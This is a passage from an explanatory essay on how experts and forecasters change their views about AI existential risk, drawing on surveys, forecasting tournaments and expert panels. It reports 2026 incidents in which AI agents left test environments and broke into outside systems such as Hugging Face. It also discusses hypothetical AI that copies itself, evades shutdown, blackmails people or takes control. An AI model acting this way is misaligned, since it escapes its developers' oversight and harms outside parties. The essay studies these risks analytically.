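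The talk included evidence of AI capabilities as well as technical arguments. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Soares showed news articles about AI systems winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He joked that if someone predicted a dangerous future for crabs, you should worry "before the crabs start winning IMO gold medals". An attendee who had not followed the news might have become more concerned because of the medals and learned little from the reasoning about goals and shutdown.

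Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper on its effects, and the paper's other author moderated the discussion. Both had reason to hope the event would change minds. To their credit, they report the experts' downward shift and discuss most of these weaknesses. Bias could more easily affect their explanation of the results than their count of who moved up and who moved down. The people missing from that count are a greater concern. Forty attendees answered only the first questionnaire, and if some of them left because the talk had not impressed them, the answers from the remaining 89 would overstate how persuasive it was.

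A better test would randomly assign volunteers to hear Soares, a well-informed sceptic or a speaker on an unrelated subject, and poll them again a few months later. If the sceptic's audience moved down as much as Soares's moved up, the result would be stronger evidence of how people respond to an hour with a confident speaker than of the merits of either case.

### Why the results are compatible

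Field's experts barely changed their views after spending a few minutes reading a short text, while many of the Harvard attendees changed theirs after listening for an hour to an advocate they could question. The experts were mostly machine-learning researchers, and the attendees were mostly members of the public who had chosen to come. Even if both groups reasoned in the same way, we would expect the Harvard audience to change more.

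The Harvard effect was also too small for Field's experiment to detect. If the attendees' first estimates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their standard deviation would be 29 points, and the average rise would be about a fifth of that. The same effect on Field's five-point scale would be about a quarter of a point. If the true difference were that size, a comparison between 22 readers of one of the warnings and 22 readers of the magazine article would be statistically significant only 10% to 20% of the time. The small trend towards concern in Field's data is therefore consistent with both an effect as large as Harvard's and no effect.

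Detecting it reliably would take 130 to 320 readers per text, depending on how consistent their answers are. At Field's completion rate of 8%, comparing two texts would require about 3,000 to 8,000 invitations. That is feasible, since AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers in 2023. A study of that size could also recruit enough people who had never encountered the arguments to analyze their answers separately.

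The existing evidence is consistent with a modest version of the unfamiliarity hypothesis. Some researchers reject a claim that people concerned about AI risk do not make. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Ng's objection about sentient AI reflected the same misunderstanding, which reading the arguments could correct. Many of Gates's interviewees also accepted the alignment argument within minutes of hearing it.

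Other participants had understood what they read and objected to it. One complained that Aschenbrenner naively extrapolated a trend that might level off. Another wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". More reading of the same kind would probably not persuade them.

*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers an explanation that fits these objections better. Its author, who is concerned about AI, thinks ideas about AGI have spread strangely slowly through machine learning, but attributes the field's inaction mostly to an implicit sense that things go well by default and that nobody needs to change course without overwhelming evidence to the contrary. This is an impression of the field, unsupported by a survey. If it is accurate, a researcher could know every safety term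 on Field's list, find no mistake in the arguments, and still see no reason to worry until they found one in a working AI system.

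## An eight-week debate between concerned experts and sceptical forecasters

A few minutes of reading or an hour of conversation may be too little to change a settled view about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran two projects in which people who disagreed about existential risk from AI debated it for months. Many of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Few of them built AI systems, so the projects show more about how disagreement persists through a long debate than about machine-learning researchers.

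### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included superforecasters and experts on the dangers discussed, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the institute's later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants had a reason to change each other's minds.

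Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts also gave higher figures for the other dangers, but the difference was largest for AI. The two groups often agreed about near-term developments in AI, so their expectations for the next few years did not explain the difference.

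Readers of the results suspected that the debate had been too shallow. Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that two months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time for even a smart person to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong, an online forum where concern about AI is common, that he was unprepared to explain his view to people who thought recent progress was mostly hype. These complaints are versions of the unfamiliarity hypothesis, applied to both sides.

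### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The institute responded with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It used a format called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in full, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

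In the tournament, all eleven sceptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected each of these eleven to give a probability above 10%, and found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then through a wider search.

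Before the debate began, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy arguing that this century may be the most important in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. All participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's position. The organisers paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, so the sceptics had far more exposure to the arguments for concern than Field's survey participants or Soares's audience at Harvard.

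Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The definition leaves out some futures that most people would call existential catastrophes, such as AI taking permanent control of the world but leaving a billion people alive and productive. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected to this. The reader mostly shared the concerned group's estimates, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

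### Who moved, and why

| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered it | 4 | 6 |
| Left it unchanged | 1 | 5 |

One more sceptic raised a forecast, but only to correct a typing error. The medians moved slightly closer together, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell.

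That fall was mainly a response to events outside the debate. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much more capable language model than its predecessors, in March 2023, and politicians and the public had begun to notice the dangers of AI. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited this change, and they account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the six forecasts fell in total. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely.

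These three had learned that governments would react more strongly than they had expected. A weak government reaction is a premise in the case for existential risk, but it has nothing to do with whether a system would be misaligned or resist shutdown. GPT-4 was the most impressive language model yet released, but nobody in the concerned group gave a higher probability at the end than at the start, presumably because they had expected systems like it.

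Discussion within the project did affect a few people. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after discussion on the forum made a takeover without extinction seem more plausible. Such a takeover fell outside the definition, so the forecast dropped even though the future did not look much better. Another had relied on an analogy with early humans, who seemed to have driven related species to extinction, but then found evidence that the record was less bleak.

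One sceptic multiplied a forecast by ten after noticing that it was inconsistent with their own expectations. On a call, they had guessed that events over the next seven years had a 50% chance of changing the forecast, almost certainly upwards. A forecast should already include the evidence one expects to see, so someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. The same reasoning applies to anyone with a very low estimate. Even after the increase, the sceptic's forecast remained far below one in a million.

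The debate had no control group, so we cannot tell exactly how much of the movement would have happened anyway. Small shifts also occur in collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with opponents in this way. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory.

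### How to score a crux

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, nearly all about events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four others, some of which were fuller versions of questions among the 33.

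For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers could then work out the forecast if the event did not happen, because the two forecasts, weighted by how likely each case was, must average to the original forecast.

Suppose a concerned participant puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 25%. The participant thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would lower the forecast to 6.2% if it did. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast must rise to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

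A good crux needs a reasonable chance of going either way as well as a large effect. An event that would send someone from 25% to 90% is a poor crux if it has one chance in ten thousand of happening, because the person will almost certainly learn nothing from it. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured the *value of information*, the average amount a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. For a catastrophe U and a possible crux C, the formula is

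VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. If the old probability is *p* and the new one is *q*, it equals *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). Because of the logarithms, going from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than going from 15% to 18%, which suits a dispute in which one side's probabilities are tiny.

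In the example, moving from 25% to 6.2% gives a divergence of about 0.0536, using base-10 logarithms, and moving from 25% to 29.7% gives 0.0025. Weighting these divergences by 20% and 80% gives the crux a value of about 0.0127. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the crux is worth about 5% as much.

Each person's own best question scored about as well, with a median of 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. It is hard to judge whether these scores are high or low, because the institute knew of no earlier project that had scored AI questions this way.

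Some popular topics, including faster American economic growth and a law requiring tests before AI systems are released, scored zero for the median member of both groups. A question about instrumental convergence also scored zero, although both groups considered the idea important. The question was whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing the same intermediate goals in different fields. One concerned participant thought such examples were too easy to produce to be informative, and one sceptic thought they would only lead people to stop trusting AI to act independently. Laboratory demonstrations may therefore do little to settle the dispute, even when they show the predicted behaviour.

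### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would bring sceptics and concerned participants closer together, since a question can be informative to both without doing so. They paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how far apart the two people in each pair expected to be once the answer was known.

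The best question for 2030 was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could do three things: plan effectively how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The two versions of this question were together the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, compared with only seven for the next best question.

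The report works through a typical pair, using invented names. Blake is a sceptic and Yael is concerned.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find the three abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Forecast if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Forecast if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael start 22.7 points apart. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly moves. If they don't, it shrinks to about 19 points. A compromise between Blake's and Yael's estimates gives a 22% chance that evaluators find the abilities, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the report's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

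Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned side becoming less worried after several quiet years. The sceptics contribute little because they think they are very unlikely to see evidence that would alarm them. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the three abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance by 2030.

A sceptic with a very low forecast should expect most evidence to change it little. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The 5% figure is therefore small partly because the sceptics were so certain, and it does not rule out an event that could bring the groups together.

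### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events in the longer run, or had different views about how to reason. The cruxes' low scores are evidence against different expectations for 2030 explaining most of the disagreement, at least for the events that participants thought to ask about.

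Misunderstanding also seems a poor explanation. At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the arguments they listed for their opponents largely matched those the opponents listed for themselves. Sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment. Concerned participants knew that sceptics doubted long chains of theory and that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone.

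The report calls this "moderate" evidence in its summary and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" is fairer, because the organisers compared the summaries themselves, a person can reproduce an argument without appreciating its strength, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. Yet if hearing the arguments properly were enough to produce substantial concern, at least a few of the sceptics should have ended well above 2% after so many hours. The debate is better evidence against a strong version of the unfamiliarity hypothesis than Field's five-minute texts, although its sceptics were chosen partly because they had already stayed sceptical through one debate.

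Both groups thought it likely that AI would surpass people at most intellectual work by 2100, contrary to what Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars would suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen next. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three sceptics said never.

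The sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to take a long time to automate, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would need robots to gain power in the physical world, and that people might decide not to use the most powerful systems. Concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development and act through computers or by paying or blackmailing people.

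The groups came closer to agreeing on a much broader question. Participants estimated the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI or people using it would cause human extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for the typical person.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
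| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%. The figures suggest that many sceptics considered AI seriously dangerous but expected the danger to arrive later. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The two groups' totals are similar, but the question had changed considerably. For AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the medians were 12% for the concerned group and 0.02% for the sceptics. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, so the dispute was not only about whether a few people would survive.

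Much of that difference concerned the goals an advanced system would have. Sceptics thought AI could have any of an enormous number of goals, very few of which would require killing everybody. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned participants appealed to instrumental convergence, arguing that an AI could want the land and energy people use without hating them. The cockroach comparison answers only part of this argument, since humans have driven many other species to extinction without meaning to.

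### Trust in arguments with many steps

Rosenberg and colleagues thought these disputes reflected a difference in what each group accepted as evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and preferred to start from how often similar things had happened before. They noted that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that most technologies have spread slowly. The concerned participants thought such comparisons unhelpful for something as new as an AI more intelligent than people. They also offered their own comparison, to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether it would be more extraordinary for AI to kill humanity or for humanity to survive alongside it.

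A concerned participant, given the name Teshi, described how people's starting assumptions affect the arithmetic. Sceptics tend to assume that things will go well and list everything that must go wrong. If catastrophe needs five independent failures, each with a 25% chance, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Concerned people tend to assume that things will go badly and list everything that must go right. If survival needs five independent successes, each with a 95% chance, its probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of catastrophe. The inputs are invented and none is strange on its own, but the results roughly match the two groups' medians.

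The starting assumption therefore matters a lot, and so does the assumption of independence. If one failure makes the next more likely, as when a misaligned system also defeats the people monitoring it, multiplying the chances of each failure makes catastrophe look too unlikely. Multiplying the chances of each success makes catastrophe look too likely if one success raises the odds of the next. One sceptic worked through Carlsmith's premises and got a probability about a hundredth of their earlier forecast. Carlsmith's own answers had produced a far higher figure, so breaking an argument into steps does not by itself bring people to the same conclusion.

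It is reasonable for forecasters to distrust long arguments, because detailed stories about the future are usually wrong, and superforecasters earned their reputation partly by not believing them. But most of the evidence for their skill comes from forecasts up to two years ahead on political questions, which can be compared with many past cases. The two groups disagree about whether this distrust works as well for something without close precedents, and neither has a record of correct forecasts over 80 years.

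The idea that worldviews explain the dispute also rests on weaker evidence than the rest of the report. The organisers inferred it from what participants wrote and said, and did not measure anyone's trust in theory before the debate. Someone who finds a conclusion absurd may start to distrust the kind of argument that led to it, so the distrust could result from the scepticism rather than cause it. The report suggests checking whether the same people divide in the same way over other subjects, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

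### Whose change of mind would matter

For both groups, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

The sceptics' best crux was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would give AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction. The median sceptic thought this 5% likely, and would put the risk at 1% if it happened and 0.02% if it did not. The concerned group's best crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say they had halved their risk estimates. The median concerned participant thought this 20% likely, and would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6% if it happened.

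Neither group gave much weight to the other's authorities. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said the outcome would not affect their forecast. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that if their views were unconvincing now, a change in those views need not matter either. This question was also the most likely to drive the groups further apart. The concerned participants were somewhat more open and would have learned a little if superforecasters had changed their views.

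Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly informational influence. Participants usually took the question as a clue to what would have happened by 2030, rather than saying that they would follow their peers. They thought that if people whose reasoning they trusted had become worried, surprising evidence had probably appeared and would probably convince them too. They did not infer this from the opinions of people whose reasoning they already thought flawed. The institute left it to future work to separate informational from normative influence.

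The explanation is plausible, and some sceptics' behaviour supports it. One doubled a very low forecast after seeing that most people's were higher, and gave "Wisdom of the crowds" as the reason. Another raised a forecast partly because they had learned how much danger AI developers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, saw in the technology. A third did so after a discussion with someone who was more worried than expected. All three treated other people's opinions as evidence, though two of them later ended with lower forecasts than they had started with.

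But a hypothetical question is a poor way to rule out social pressure. Someone who would change their view to keep colleagues' respect would also predict changing it when those colleagues did, and would probably give a more flattering reason. Trusting one's own side is compatible with either kind of influence. The superforecaster question also has a problem because nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters themselves. If the median superforecaster's estimate rises to 5%, many superforecasters must have become more worried, and a participant could expect to be one of them without being influenced by anyone.

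The result still helps predict how views might spread. A well-known alignment researcher who announces a change of mind may influence people who already trust alignment researchers but have no effect on the sceptics. The first respected sceptic to become worried would give other sceptics more information than another concerned expert would.

### Demonstrations, and the incidents of 2026

The sceptics said their views would shift mainly in response to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. They mentioned systems that could copy themselves and evade shutdown, AI that interfered in an election on its own initiative, and a series of increasingly deadly accidents. In 2026, AI agents left their developers' test environments and entered outside systems, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

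These incidents are closer to what the sceptics asked for than another theoretical argument would be, or an experiment designed to provoke bad behaviour. They show agents acting outside the limits their developers meant to set. However, the project's best shared crux requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Breaking into another company's servers may be a step towards all three, but it does not establish them on its own. Hacking is more directly relevant to another question, which is whether developers will disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power in one of several listed ways. The median sceptic expected their estimate to rise only from 0.12% to 0.20% if developers did so.

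People on each side could also interpret the incidents to suit their existing views. One sceptic had said in advance that even a positive finding on all three abilities might not be alarming, because a system might only just pass, it need not harm anybody, and people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some concerned participants said such a finding would make them less worried, because it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time. Others thought it would show that dangerous systems were arriving sooner.

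Both groups' predictions about how they would change their forecasts are an unreliable guide to what they would do. In a ten-minute exercise, the median sceptic predicted a forecast of 0.25% if evaluators found the three abilities. In the hour-long version, the figure was 1%. The concerned group predicted in the short exercise that the deadly accidents would raise their median forecast to 37%, but in the long one that the accidents would lower it to 17%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies would not affect their forecasts much, but several then lowered them because politicians had begun to take AI seriously.

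So the answers from 2023 don't show how people responded to the incidents. To measure that, someone would need to ask the same 22 people the original question again and find out what had changed their minds, or compare answers from before and after the summer of 2026 in a repeated survey, such as the expert panel that the institute later set up. Even if every sceptic treated the incidents as the full demonstration described in the crux, their own answers imply that their median would be about 1%, still a twentieth of the concerned group's.

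### Who took part, and how well they forecast

The sceptics in this project are not typical of sceptical AI researchers. The superforecasters have only an outsider's knowledge of neural networks, and several said so when technical questions came up. A machine-learning researcher can check technical claims against daily experience, but may also have a career to protect. The concerned group is also unrepresentative, because staff at Open Philanthropy, which had long funded work on AI risk, recommended people who could explain the case for concern well. The project had eleven people on each side, all chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it provides little evidence about researchers in the middle, who may be easier to persuade.

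By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally well overall. Neither group's general forecasting skill is therefore a good reason to adopt its view of existential risk. But the questions covered several subjects, so one group could still have been more accurate on AI.

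The experts came closer than the superforecasters to predicting when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. One question cannot establish which group understands AI better, and this one tested beliefs about capabilities, not about whether capable systems would be misaligned.

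Faster progress should still matter to some sceptics, because many of them expected the worst dangers from AI to come in later centuries. If powerful AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, some of those dangers could fall before 2100. Just becoming certain that it will arrive by 2100 would barely raise their forecasts, since they already gave that a 90% chance.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute says that questions resolving by 2030 will help show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk. This is a separate question from which group scored higher.

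## Repeated surveys while AI systems improved

If evidence of more capable AI changes researchers' minds, they should answer the same question differently after AI systems improve. AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers almost the same questions since 2016. It finished its 2022 survey a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It ran the next one in October 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4 and many well-known scientists had signed a public warning about extinction from AI.

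### The dates moved and the risk estimates did not

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the two later rounds. In each round, AI Impacts asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is more demanding than AGI because it includes physical work.

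| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Where they had published | NeurIPS or ICML | NeurIPS or ICML | Those two or four other venues |
| 50% chance that machines beat people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of the same | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
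| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, mean | Not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |

AI Impacts also ran a round in 2024, but had not yet published the results in October 2025.

The date by which surveyed researchers expected machines to beat people at every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey. The larger shift is very unlikely to be due to chance. It probably isn't due to the 2023 survey's wider range of publication venues either, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as the others.

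Wording affected these dates even more than a year of AI progress did. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and they put it 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance by certain fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. But AI Impacts combined the answers to both wordings in the same way each time, so wording can't explain why the date moved. Researchers revised their forecasts for specific abilities much less between 2022 and 2023, moving the dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, an average of one year earlier.

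AI Impacts asked about risk in two main ways. It told respondents to assume that machines better than people at every task will exist, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 and 2023, it also asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

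The mean answer to the extinction question rose by half a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Only 149 people answered it in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023, so the true mean could have risen by about four points or fallen by about three, but a large rise is unlikely. Researchers had just seen AI capabilities improve sharply and many respected colleagues issue warnings, but neither seems to have changed the average estimate much.

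The unchanged median of 5% is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks, because people like round numbers. Many answer 5% or 10%, and few answer anything in between. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the extinction question gave at least 10%. If that share had been three or four percentage points higher, the median would probably have been 10%. In another version of the question, about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%.

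The median also does not show a drop in the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. That share fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, too large a drop to be chance with samples of this size. Either researchers became somewhat less worried in the year after ChatGPT's release, or a different mix of researchers took part. Neither measure shows concern about extinction rising along with expectations of faster progress.

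Researchers became warier of AI between 2016 and 2022, although their forecast of when machines would overtake people hardly changed. In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, according to Grace and colleagues. By 2022 the figure was 68%, and the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome had fallen from 20% to 10%. The forecast changed sharply in the 2023 survey, but researchers were not much warier, with 70% wanting safety research to have a higher priority. These surveys can't show what caused the earlier shift in attitudes, which may have come from arguments, from new systems such as GPT-3 or from colleagues.

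### What a new sample each time can show

The AI Impacts surveys are *repeated cross-sections*, meaning that each round takes a new sample from the same kind of population. They can show that opinion in the field has shifted, but not which individuals changed their minds. If 40% of researchers are concerned in two rounds, nobody may have changed their mind, or a quarter of the field may have become concerned while another quarter stopped being concerned.

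A field's average opinion can also change without anyone changing their mind, because new people join and others leave. Half the respondents in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so most of them could not have taken part in 2016. Someone who entered the field because large language models looked exciting may have different views from someone who began when neural networks were unfashionable.

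The results could also be biased if the people who declined to answer held different views. When Grace (2024) posted the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI might not have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These are good reasons to doubt that activists produced the 5% median. A bias that stays the same in every round largely cancels out when rounds are compared, so it would affect the trend more if the publicity of 2023 had changed who wanted to take part.

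To see whether individuals change their minds, researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly, as a *panel*. But panel members drop out, and answering questions about AI every month may make those who remain think about it more than their colleagues do.

### The same people nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute began such a panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel's averages therefore do not represent machine-learning researchers alone, although the institute found few differences between the groups in the early rounds. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

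The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on wave 8, which ran in April and May 2026 and was the first to repeat a question from wave 1. For that question, panellists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale comparing AI's impact on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10.

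| Average expected level | Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. The level that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in wave 1 to "technology of the century" in wave 8.

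The average answer changed little between the two waves, but some people's answers changed more. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both, 15% (about 40 people) moved up by more than one level and 11% (about 29) moved down by more than one. Most of this movement cancelled out in the average, so a survey that didn't track individuals would have missed it. Some of it was probably noise, since few people would spread their probabilities in exactly the same way twice.

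This question measures how important panellists expect AI to be, not whether they expect its effects to be good. Someone who moved from level 8 to level 9 may have become more hopeful, more frightened or both.

Wave 8 also included a question about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

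The 2050 estimate can't be compared with the 2047 in AI Impacts' survey, because the two questions differ in their definitions, in who answered and in how the organisers combined the answers. The later date is therefore not evidence that three years of rapid progress led experts to expect advanced AI slightly later. The panel will need to repeat its own question to show a trend.

AI progress nearly overtook the panel's shorter-term forecasts while the survey was still open. Panellists predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey began on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Panellists who repeatedly have to catch up with progress can be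 expected to predict earlier dates.

### Predicting the panel instead of the world

For the AGI question, forecasters predict when *most panellists will agree* that AGI exists, which may differ from when the forecasters themselves expect it to exist. A forecaster might expect AGI in 2035 but expect the panel to argue about the label until 2045. Similar wording caused a dispute over one of the panel's earlier results.

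The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute then asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the first version of the institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

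A critic who writes as titotal explained why the two figures differ, after another reader noticed the problem. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, the expert expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expert should then predict that 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel will choose "rapid". Under the same assumptions, an expert who predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

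Nobody knows how many panellists worked this out. The scenarios were three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Those who answered the simpler question by mistake meant 23% literally, so the average probably mixes answers to two different questions.

The institute corrected its report but defended the design, arguing that even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a panellist who will always vote "rapid" can still usefully forecast how everyone else will vote. A reader commenting on titotal's article noted that researchers sometimes ask about other people's opinions to get more honest answers, which could help when people fear looking foolish. But as titotal argued, a single number can't separate what panellists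 believe about AI from what they believe about the panel. Asking about each separately would solve the problem. The dispute concerned one of 18 questions, and titotal did not think it undermined the report as a whole.

### How the format changes the answer

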